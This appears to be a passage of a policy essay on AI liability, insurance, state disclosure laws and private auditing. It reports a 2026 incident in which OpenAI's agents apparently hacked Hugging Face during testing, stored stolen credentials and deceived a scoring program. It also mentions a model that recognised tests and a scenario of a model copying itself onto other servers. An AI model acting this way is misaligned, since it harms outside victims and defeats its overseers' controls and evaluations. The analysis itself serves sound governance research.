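Hanson expects many near misses, but this depends on failures being more or less independent, and they may not be. A system capable enough to hide its plans from its owners is probably also capable enough to resist them. It may avoid small mistakes until it can succeed, in which case the near misses would stop just as the danger becomes serious. Weil admits that if developers think near misses are unlikely, they may rationally take too much risk. One of the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack calls it, in Planned Obsolescence, a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

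Near misses seem to be common but easy to overlook. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of problematic behaviour by agents. In May, someone attacked RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (Dickinson Wright, 2026) reports that independent researchers only later connected the attack to OpenAI's agents. If only one near miss in ten leads to a judgment, the $84 billion charge has to rise tenfold, and the company again can't pay it.

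Large damages would also give companies a reason to hide what happened. OpenAI invited outsiders in, gave them more than a thousand transcripts and published its own report, which people suing the company now quote. A developer that expected to pay $1.2 billion might investigate less and write less down. METR's investigators admit that they worried their report would discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Hanson's formula triples the damages for negligent monitoring, but a plaintiff has to prove the negligence too, usually from the company's own records. Liability for near misses probably needs a legal duty to report them.

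### Proving who caused the harm

Causation was easy to establish at Hugging Face once both companies cooperated. Among the files its agents had stored outside the company, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials, including two that Hugging Face had already replaced after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's server. Without OpenAI's help, they could have shown only that someone had attacked them. METR has since called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation could take weeks or months.

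Cases involving several companies or criminal misuse would be harder. If one company builds a model, another adapts it and a third sells it, Weil would let the victim sue any company whose part was abnormally dangerous. In most American states, the victim could then collect the full sum from one of them, which could seek the others' shares. Courts often treat a stranger's deliberate crime as breaking the link between a company's conduct and the harm, unless the company should have foreseen the crime.

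Some harms spread too widely for lawsuits to address. In one of Weil's examples, Meta releases an open model that helps Chinese developers catch up, OpenAI hurries in response, and its next system hurts people. No court would make Meta pay, so Weil thinks open models may need direct regulation. He also grants that liability fails if a government takes over AI development, or if companies move to countries whose courts won't enforce the judgments.

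Liability therefore works better for an accident with a misaligned agent inside one identifiable company than for a huge crime that a stranger commits with someone else's model, the danger that worries Ball most.

### Juries and lawyers

Sceptics who distrust officials because of their incentives should also consider the incentives in a courtroom. Jurors meet the victim but not the people who benefit from a product, so they may overweight harm as much as the officials who review drugs do. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several American manufacturers out of the market, and in response Congress set up a compensation fund and restricted the suits in 1986. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Ball objects to letting juries judge the design of algorithms. Hanson's formula would leave juries less of this to judge, but they would still have to decide whether a model's values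 had changed greatly.

Weil doesn't think juries have to be accurate. Companies respond to the damages they expect, so random errors will roughly cancel out unless juries consistently lean one way. The vaccine cases suggest that juries are sometimes biased in this way.

Lawyers are also a small group with a lot to gain, the kind that Olson expected to organise. A firm working for a third of the award would collect $405 million from the Hugging Face judgment in the example, so trial lawyers would lobby for a high *F*, while developers would lobby for caps and immunities. Sending most of the money to a diffuse recipient, as Hanson suggests, keeps victims from profiting, but lawyers would still profit unless the statute also limited their fees.

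Still, courts have one advantage over an agency. A jury disbands after the trial, so it has no budget to expand, and companies can't offer its members jobs in the hope of a favourable ruling next year.

### Claims and bills in late 2026

The Hugging Face attack has led to at least one lawsuit, but not from Hugging Face. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law. It is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law because, it says, the attack forced it to divert staff and money. It seeks a court order, not damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

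The suit rests partly on AB 316, a 2025 California law that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but the plaintiff must still prove the case.

Federal anti-hacking law is harder to apply, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, treat a developer's exposure under the act as an open question in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier asked in August why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI, and compared the attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. But Robert Morris released his program on purpose, even if he didn't mean it to do damage. LASST tries to meet the intent requirement by alleging that OpenAI's staff were wilfully blind.

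A federal appeals court ruled in August that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the act against Perplexity, whose agents had accessed customers' private accounts. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that those agents were working for human users, so the ruling doesn't settle how the act applies to an agent that nobody directed. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* suggests that Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may have no offence that covers negligently releasing such a system.

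Negligence may fit best. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* argues that OpenAI chose to switch off its safety filters and ran models with offensive abilities in an environment that could not contain them. It quotes Alex Tabarrok, the FDA critic, who calls the cost such a test imposes on outsiders "a classic externality". Victims have also begun to test strict liability, though not for hacking. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, are suing OpenAI over the design of ChatGPT, and MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists both strict liability and negligence among their claims.

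Developers are using contracts to pass the risk on to customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can settle whether the provider or its customer pays, but it can't bind an outsider like Hugging Face, which never signed it.

Two proposals in Congress would change the law. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would make both developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents, Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, has proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

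Criminal liability would lack some of what sceptics like about tort law, because a prosecutor decides whom to charge, and a government that wanted to punish a developer could use that power. Court orders raise a similar problem. The order LASST wants would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers but let OpenAI decide how. But Lotz reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. If a judge agreed, one state would have paused the company's development without passing a law.

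The prospects for both bills are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate, so a liability law that Trump vetoed would need votes from at least 11 Republican senators.

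## Insurance in place of a regulator

An insurer that covers a developer's accidents has its own reason to prevent them. It can charge careless clients more, require safeguards before selling a policy, inspect clients during the year, or turn them away. A regulator does much the same, but an insurer that misjudges the danger loses its own money, and a client who finds the insurer unreasonable can go to a competitor. Regulation sceptics who want developers to pay for harm, such as Robin Hanson, therefore tend to want them to carry insurance too.

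Insurance can't replace liability, though. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on an official report, warns that insurance probably won't work without liability. A company that owes nothing for an accident has nothing to insure. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that California's SB 53 caps financial penalties at $1 million. An insurer would have little reason to send engineers into a laboratory to avoid a penalty that small.

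### The price of a safeguard

Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that leads to a $1 billion claim. The fair premium, which just covers the insurer's average loss, is $10 million a year. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5 percent and the fair premium to $5 million, so buying it would leave the developer $3 million a year better off. If the insurer has to spend $1 million a year checking that the safeguard works, the two companies still have a gain of $2 million a year to share.

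If the insurer doesn't check whether the safeguard is running, it may charge $10 million either way, and the developer then has no financial reason to pay for the safeguard. This problem is called moral hazard. How much insurance helps therefore depends on what the developer would have done without insurance.

| Developer's position | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Does it spend the $2 million? |
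|---|---|---|
| No insurance, can pay the full $1 billion | $5 million | Yes |
| No insurance, can pay only $200 million | $1 million | No |
| Insurance, with a premium that reflects the safeguard | $5 million | Yes |
| Insurance, with the same premium either way | Nothing | No |

Insurance makes the poorer developer more careful if the insurer can monitor its precautions. The richer developer would have bought the safeguard anyway, so insurance doesn't change its behavior if the insurer can monitor it, and makes it less careful if the insurer can't. An insurer that can't monitor its client may instead require the client to pay the first part of any claim. With these figures, the client's share would have to exceed $400 million before buying the safeguard saved it money.

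An insurer's interests also differ from the public's. It doesn't share in the benefits of a new model, so, like an official who reviews drugs, it may lose more by accepting a bad client than by refusing a good one. Unlike the official, though, an insurer can legally accept more money from a developer to take on the risk.

### When insurers have reduced harm

Insurers have sometimes made their clients safer and sometimes less safe. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout collects the evidence and tries to explain why. He works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI products, though he says the company didn't fund the research.

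| Type of insurance | What the studies he cites found |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks | Insurance reduced harm |
| Small, frequent pollution | Insurance helped slightly or made things worse |
| Cars | One study found strong moral hazard, but another found that drivers who let insurers monitor them became 30 percent safer |
| Lawsuits by employees | Insurers mostly taught employers how to avoid being sued |
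| Lawsuits against company directors | Insurers often did little to prevent misconduct |

The contrast between the two kinds of pollution is the most useful for AI. When claims are small and frequent, an insurer can set a price, wait for the data and adjust. If a single claim might ruin the insurer, it has to study the danger in advance. Insurance staff told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention.

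Most of the successes involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their clients. A mutual's clients keep the savings from better safety and can press one another to be safer. Insurers that specialise in one industry also do well because they learn how it works. A single dominant insurer has more reason to pay for safety research, since competitors can't use the results to win its customers.

The worst failures occurred where avoiding blame was cheaper than avoiding harm. Cyber insurers sometimes supplied lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because written findings might prove negligence, so the client learned less about how the attack had happened. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, which leaves lawyers less to argue about, and laws requiring companies to disclose incidents.

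Insurers also struggle with harm that appears decades later, such as asbestos disease, and with crime. A company can't buy cover for attacks it commits on purpose, and Trout says that insurers "will never replace the police". A developer might still insure itself against claims over someone else's misuse of its model, but criminals change their methods, which makes the risk hard to price.

Like liability, insurance is therefore better suited to accidents with misaligned systems than to misuse. Seven months before the attack on Hugging Face, Trout published several examples of catastrophic accidents, including one in which a model copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. The real attack was smaller, but Hugging Face demanded $100 million of computing power, which is roughly Trout's threshold for a catastrophic accident.

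### Nuclear power as a precedent

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring a new technology that could cause a catastrophe. In the 1950s American utilities wouldn't build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers wouldn't sell enough of it. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to buy the private cover available, $60 million for each large plant. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the law capped liability for an accident at $560 million, the sum of the two.

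In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with money from the industry. The system now has three parts.

| Part of the claim | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The first part | A pool of private insurers, American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million per site |
| The next part | All operators of large reactors, after the accident | About $166 million per reactor, or $15.5 billion in all |
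| Anything above about $16 billion | Nobody automatically, because liability ends there | Congress decides |

The second part works as insurance without a yearly premium. If one company's reactor melts down, a company that owns ten reactors elsewhere may owe $1.66 billion, paid at about $25 million a year per reactor. Every operator therefore has a financial reason to worry about the others' safety.

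That reason alone was not enough to make operators police one another effectively. Trout notes that they set up an effective system only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, although insurers already covered the plant. They then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, and a mutual that insures only its members and now uses the inspections in setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stands behind both and can revoke a licence. Nuclear power is therefore a precedent for insurance alongside a strict regulator, which Jason Crawford accuses of over-caution.

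The insurers seem to have judged the danger well. According to a 1981 study that Trout cites, their premiums implied one serious accident in every 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest official estimate was one in every 20,000 years. Later experience was closer to the insurers' figure. But insurers add a margin when they are uncertain, so their premiums will look accurate whenever an official estimate of the risk is too low, and this one success doesn't show that they could estimate the odds of an AI accident.

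The law's cap on liability should trouble regulation sceptics most. The 2011 Fukushima disaster has cost well over $100 billion. If an American accident cost $160 billion, the industry would pay a tenth, so the law gives operators much less reason to prevent a very large accident than a moderate one. The public bears the rest of the risk without charging operators for it.

An AI version would have far fewer companies to share the cost. If five developers wanted a $16 billion fund on top of a $500 million private policy, each would have to promise about $3 billion. The richest could afford that, but they would also be promising to pay for rivals whose safety they couldn't check.

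### What AI developers could buy

A supporter of Hanson's approach has proposed that the most ambitious AI developers carry between $10 billion and $100 billion of insurance. This is meant to discipline companies that are overconfident but would still respond to the cost of a medium-sized disaster. Insurers will not sell nearly that much. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might cover an AI catastrophe up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the amount covered. He expects that nobody would sell a policy for much more than $500 million.

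The bottom of the proposed range is twenty times that limit. If the same rates applied, $10 billion of cover would cost between $600 million and $1 billion a year, and $100 billion would cost between $6 billion and $10 billion. Trout estimates that the most cover any company in any industry can buy is about $20 billion.

Even $20 billion of cover would do little to slow a race. In the earlier example of two companies competing for a $100 billion market, a company gains $22 billion by going fast while its rival is careful, and adds 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. A fair premium would cancel that gain only if the company carried at least $220 billion of cover.

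Insurers hold back partly because many AI losses may occur at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $100 million AI failure claim. On average it pays $100 million a year. European regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to cover their losses in all but one year in 200. If the failures are independent, the insurer will face more than four claims less often than that, so $400 million is enough. But if all 100 businesses rely on one model that fails everywhere at once, there is a 1 percent chance each year of $10 billion in claims. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs 25 times as much capital.

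In 2025 and 2026 some insurers withdrew from covering AI while others began to cover it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, announced exclusions for generative AI in late 2025. Older policies mostly didn't mention AI, and brokers expected them to pay for most of the harms so far, such as false statements and copyright claims. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) describes start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch competing to fill the gaps in coverage. Established companies such as Chubb and Munich Re also sell AI cover.

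These new policies cover small and medium failures of AI products. Most existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which leaves out much of what safety advocates fear. According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic can't buy enough insurance even for their current lawsuits.

The lack of past claims makes premiums hard to set. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, draw on cyber insurance, where the technology and the attackers keep changing. They expect insurers to set AI premiums by a company's size and industry, because its safety practices are too hard to judge. In the example of the $2 million safeguard, every similar developer would pay $10 million with or without it, so nobody would buy the safeguard.

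Trout replies that such a premium would still discourage risky activity, because a developer would cancel a project worth less than its premium, even though it had no reason to make the remaining projects safer. He also argues that AI is easier to test than a reactor, since an insurer can cheaply pay people to attack a live model. He adds that insurers can demand basic precautions without knowing exactly what each is worth, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. But attacking a model reveals less if the model recognises tests, as Astra often did.

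### Required insurance is still a rule

Trout concludes that insurance could reduce harm from AI a good deal, but won't unless governments require it. He worries mainly that companies are racing, that each would rather leave expensive safety research to its rivals, and that young companies with optimistic founders underestimate rare disasters. One developer's accident could also ruin every developer's reputation. He puts less weight on the judgment-proof problem. When he wrote, Anthropic was worth about $60 billion and might have struggled to pay a $20 billion claim, but it is worth far more now.

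He compares two ways of writing the insurance requirement. A broad one would make many developers and their business customers each carry about $100 million in coverage, with exclusions allowed. Insurers would exclude catastrophes and make little effort, while Google and Microsoft would insure themselves through subsidiaries that cover only the parent company.

His preferred version would apply only to the few companies at the frontier. They would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons, from a financially strong insurer that they didn't individually own. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make the insurance industry create a joint pool if the developers didn't.

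Officials would thus decide which companies must buy cover, how much, against which dangers and from whom. A developer that couldn't get insurance would have to stop, so insurers would work much like a licensing agency. This is ex ante regulation, even though private staff would do the inspections. Regulation sceptics can still prefer it, because an insurer that asks for pointless safeguards has to justify their cost to its clients, but they can't claim it keeps the government out.

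The mutual raises the problem of capture that Stigler identified in regulation. The leading developers would own the only insurer that could satisfy the law, and it would set safety conditions for anyone trying to join them at the frontier. Trout says federal law forbids a mutual from arbitrarily excluding an AI company, but the mutual could still set premiums or conditions that suit its founders. He also admits that a dominant insurer might prefer low standards under negligence law, since courts often judge care by what the rest of the industry does.

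People who sell insurance would profit from a requirement to buy it. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, compare AI insurance with the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin promoted in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer buildings. Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist co-founded the company that employs Trout. Dattani is also on the board of METR, and Kvist is on the board of the Center for AI Safety, so they could be both bootleggers and Baptists. However, Trout sees little reason to require insurance for ordinary product failures, and this counts against a purely selfish reading because the company operates in that market.

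The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld argues, in an abstract reposted by LexBlog, that customers would pay for some of this cover twice. If an AI product injures someone who has health insurance, their insurer may already pay for the treatment. Strict liability adds a second insurer, whose premiums raise the product's price. Geistfeld therefore thinks strict liability could leave people worse off even if it made products somewhat safer. His objection is weaker for a catastrophe, because many victims' own policies would exclude it too.

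### What a refusal to insure shows

Safety advocates object that insurance fails where they most want protection. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed "any plausible insurance policy". It therefore recommends punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Trout agrees that nobody can insure against extinction, but he expects safeguards against smaller catastrophes to reduce the risk of extinction too. Like Hanson's scheme for near misses, this depends on smaller incidents having similar causes to the worst ones.

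A coverage limit also brings back the judgment-proof problem, because an insurer whose policy pays at most $2 billion has no financial reason to distinguish a $2 billion accident from one a thousand times worse.

Defenders of insurance can answer that a refusal is useful information. Insurers make money by selling coverage, so if none will cover a model at any price its developer can afford, people with no stake in the AI race have examined the risk and declined it. Insurers' reluctance can also raise standards. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* notes that in the 2010s insurers grew nervous about cyberattacks they couldn't assess, and precautions such as multi-factor authentication became normal as a result.

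But an insurer may refuse cover because it lacks information or capital, not because the model is dangerous. If it would sell $300 million of cover but not $3 billion, the refusal is better evidence about its finances than about the model. Willingness to insure can mislead too. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. After paying out $32.5 billion, many stopped covering it or raised their prices sharply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers price a danger fairly well once they have identified it, however uncertain the odds, but badly when it hasn't occurred to them.

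Insurers have identified the danger of AI, and a sceptic could reasonably treat their caution as better evidence than a developer's assurances. But people may not act on that caution. When insurers wouldn't cover nuclear reactors in the 1950s, Congress capped the operators' liability and promised public money, and the utilities built them anyway.

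## Transparency rules and private verification

An insurer can charge a careless developer more only if it can identify the carelessness, and a jury can't punish carelessness that nobody recorded. Disclosure rules provide this information without regulating what the developer builds.

Regulation sceptics accept transparency rules more readily than other rules, largely because they require so little of officials. Officials enforcing a disclosure rule mostly have to check that a document exists and isn't false, rather than predict what a model will do. This takes less expertise and leaves them with fewer favours to grant. Developers don't have to wait for permission, so officials who fear blame can't delay them.

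The formula for judging a rule leads to the same conclusion. Publishing documents probably adds very little danger, so a rule requiring it can be worth having even if it removes only a small part of the risk. Suppose ten developers each spend $25 million a year on compliance, and the rule removes 1 percent of the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe. If the rule adds no danger, it is worth having whenever *p*, the chance of catastrophe without the rule, is above 0.025 percent, or one in 4,000. Someone who thinks that the danger is modest and that officials are nearly useless can still support the rule.

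### Two Californian bills

Dean Ball opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and supported SB 53 a year later, although state senator Scott Wiener sponsored both. The first version of SB 1047 would have required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capabilities, in some cases before training it. Ball thought nobody could know that. He also objected that the bill regulated models instead of their use, and that it could hold developers responsible for harm done with models that others had altered.

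Amendments removed the perjury clause, but developers would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, so a court would have had to decide which precautions were reasonable. SB 53 mostly avoids that question, because the company writes its own plan and must publish and follow it. Ball credited the drafters with respecting technical reality and showing some restraint. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, earlier proposals had included outside audits, which the final law left out.

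A safety advocate can fairly call this a weak requirement, because a company that promises little in its plan can easily follow it.

### Which companies to cover

A disclosure rule still has to define whom it covers, and thresholds based on training compute go out of date as engineers become more efficient. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed basing coverage on the company instead of the model, for example on how much it spends on AI research and development. They argued that much of the danger comes from how a company works as a whole, including how it protects its models and uses them internally. A company also knows its budget in advance, but it may not know how much compute a model will use until engineers finish adjusting it.

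SB 53 uses both compute and revenue thresholds. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Four hypothetical companies show how the choice of threshold matters.

| Company | Compute above 10²⁶ | SB 53's main duties | Research spending above $1 billion |
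|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer with $20 billion in revenue | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| New laboratory that spends $3 billion a year and sells nothing | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Supermarket chain that trains one large model for $200 million | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Developer with $2 billion in revenue, $2 billion in research spending and very efficient methods | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

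The second company is realistic. By 2025 Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised billions of dollars without a product to sell. Research spending looks like the best of the three measures in this table, but accountants have some freedom over what counts as research. A company near the threshold could book some of its research costs as customer support, or pay a separate firm to do the work.

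California's legislature expected the definitions in SB 53 to become outdated. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, shows that the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to them every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law applies to it and whether outsiders can verify this. But it can only make recommendations, so the legislature must still vote to change the threshold, which limits how far officials can stretch the law.

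### What the three state laws require

New York and Illinois have copied most of California's SB 53. In all three states, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework in each law. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does if so, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally evades its controls. A company that materially changes its plan must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

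Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and any role outsiders played in them. It must send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. All of the laws prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk but excuse honest and reasonable mistakes. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why.

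The laws differ mainly in reporting and enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits from 2028 |
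| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | None | Yes, with an anonymous channel inside the company |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

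All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York cut its fines by 90% when it amended its law in March 2026. The final versions of both the RAISE Act and SB 53 are weaker than their sponsors first proposed.

The fines are tiny for the companies that matter most. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in enough to cover a $1 million fine in about 26 minutes, and even a company just over the $500 million line does so in less than a day. If following its own safety plan would delay a release worth $10 billion a year by one week, a company saves roughly $190 million by breaking the plan and paying a $3 million fine. The laws therefore depend on embarrassment and on how others use the information. A plaintiff could help prove negligence, for example, by showing a jury that a company ignored its own plan.

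The laws count only specific kinds of catastrophe, such as help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's control, which partly addresses Dwarkesh Patel's worry about vague terms. But they exclude lawful federal government activity, so they offer no protection against the government using AI for legal mass surveillance.

New York's law is the easiest to expand because its new office can impose further reporting and publication duties by regulation. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) also highlights this rulemaking power. Large developers must file a statement of ownership with the office and pay its running costs, and they may not operate in New York without a current statement. This is a much weaker power than licensing because the office doesn't judge the model, but it gives the state a list of companies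 and a staff that they pay for. In Jason Crawford's history of drug law, regulation began with similarly modest powers.

### SB 53's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment in November, is the fullest assessment of SB 53. It describes the law as a way out of a dilemma, since AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while late ones may leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and gives the state some means to check their claims. The resulting evidence can then guide later laws. Ball, who advised the Carnegie project, wants something similar from a first law.

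A year is too short for much of that evidence to have appeared. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first summary of incidents until January 2027, and the summary will leave out the companies' names. Singer and colleagues consider basic questions still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the safety plans should be, and how officials should sort the incident reports. They want California to improve its ability to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

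The attack on Hugging Face shows why incident-reporting rules need work. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or injury, and a third requires catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI's agents got round its controls in a test of hacking, not deception, so the exclusion might not apply. But they mostly deceived a scoring program rather than OpenAI. A lawyer could therefore argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report the year's most important near miss.

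Even if it did, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report, and the report would have been confidential. OpenAI in fact told the public the day after it linked its agents to the break-in. The law would matter more with a company that wanted to keep quiet.

SB 53 was already in force in February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The law required the company to publish its new policy and a justification but not to keep the promise, as one would expect from a rule that lets companies set their own standards. Customers, reporters and legislators learned of the change.

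The Carnegie project also shows how small this field is. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined the Californian office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and Ball has moved to OpenAI. Such moves can lead to regulatory capture, though they don't make the analysis wrong and California needs people who know the subject.

### Private regulators

With disclosure alone, the public has to trust that what a company publishes is accurate. Someone has to check it, and sceptics of AI regulation would mostly prefer that government officials not do the checking.

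Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, develop an idea they first published in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is the Anthropic co-founder who recommended Winter and Bullock's essay. They think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, but leaving the rules to industry standards bodies lets unelected people decide questions of value, such as how much safety to give up for efficiency. They propose dividing the work, with the government setting the results it wants. It can set these as a number, such as how often a bank approves fraudulent transactions, or as a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.

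Private companies then apply for licences to regulate, and must show that their methods achieve those results. Each AI developer or user must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can write requirements, monitor its clients and penalise violations. A private regulator of banks might build its own AI system to sample their transactions continuously. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to reward regulators that get the same safety at a lower cost, and to attract investment in testing methods that governments wouldn't develop. A regulator could also work in many countries if it got a licence in each.

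Under the scheme in Ball's 2025 paper on private governance, a government also licenses the private bodies, but no company has to join. A developer that meets a body's safety standards gets protection from lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models. The body checks the developer regularly and can revoke its certificate, and a reckless or deceitful developer would lose the protection regardless. The government can revoke the licence of a body that overlooks its clients' failures. Ball also wants these bodies to stand between the state and the companies.

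Early drafts of California's SB 813 followed Ball's idea fairly closely and offered certified developers a defence in court. A later version, described in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a state commission to set minimum and advanced standards. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 includes neither the defence nor the commission. It gives an existing state agency until 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as independent verification organisations (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called the law a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. No developer has to hire one of these organisations, and in a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive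 of, the action".

Illinois went further by requiring large developers to undergo an audit. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted plans, although the company may forbid it to take notes or remove documents. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

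| Scheme | Must a developer take part? | Who pays the verifier | Who licenses the verifier | What happens to a developer that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Yes | The developer | The government | The private regulator can penalise it |
| Ball's private governance | No | The developer | The government | It loses its protection from misuse lawsuits |
| California's SB 813 | No | The developer, at market rates | A state agency | No penalty, but a plaintiff might use the result |
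| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, if large | The developer | Nobody | The report is published, and the attorney general can seek a fine |

The Illinois auditor checks only whether the developer has followed the law and its own plan. A company with a dangerous model and a weak plan could therefore pass every audit.

The protection from lawsuits that Ball offers as a reward may also be worth less than it seems. If a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of losing a $5 billion lawsuit over misuse, protection saves it $50 million a year, and it would accept a good deal of inspection in return. But courts often excuse a company when a stranger commits the crime. If that lowered the chance to 0.05 percent, the protection would be worth only $2.5 million a year, and few companies would bother. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to join Ball's scheme only if liability were strong, and the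 scheme removes that liability for those that join. This is a good trade for the public only if the verifiers prevent at least as much harm as the lawsuits would have.

Another Californian law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone selling audits of compliance with the state's AI laws after January 1, 2029 must register, pay a fee and publish their methods. Auditors can't assess systems they helped to build or have an interest that would compromise their judgment. The state can remove auditors that break the rules and refer them to the attorney general.

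The law gives licensed accountants easier terms. It treats them as meeting its requirements on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards, and it sends complaints about them to the state's accountancy board. This may be sensible, since accountants already have rules of this kind. But a law that requires auditors to register and makes compliance easier for an established profession also fits the pattern Stigler described.

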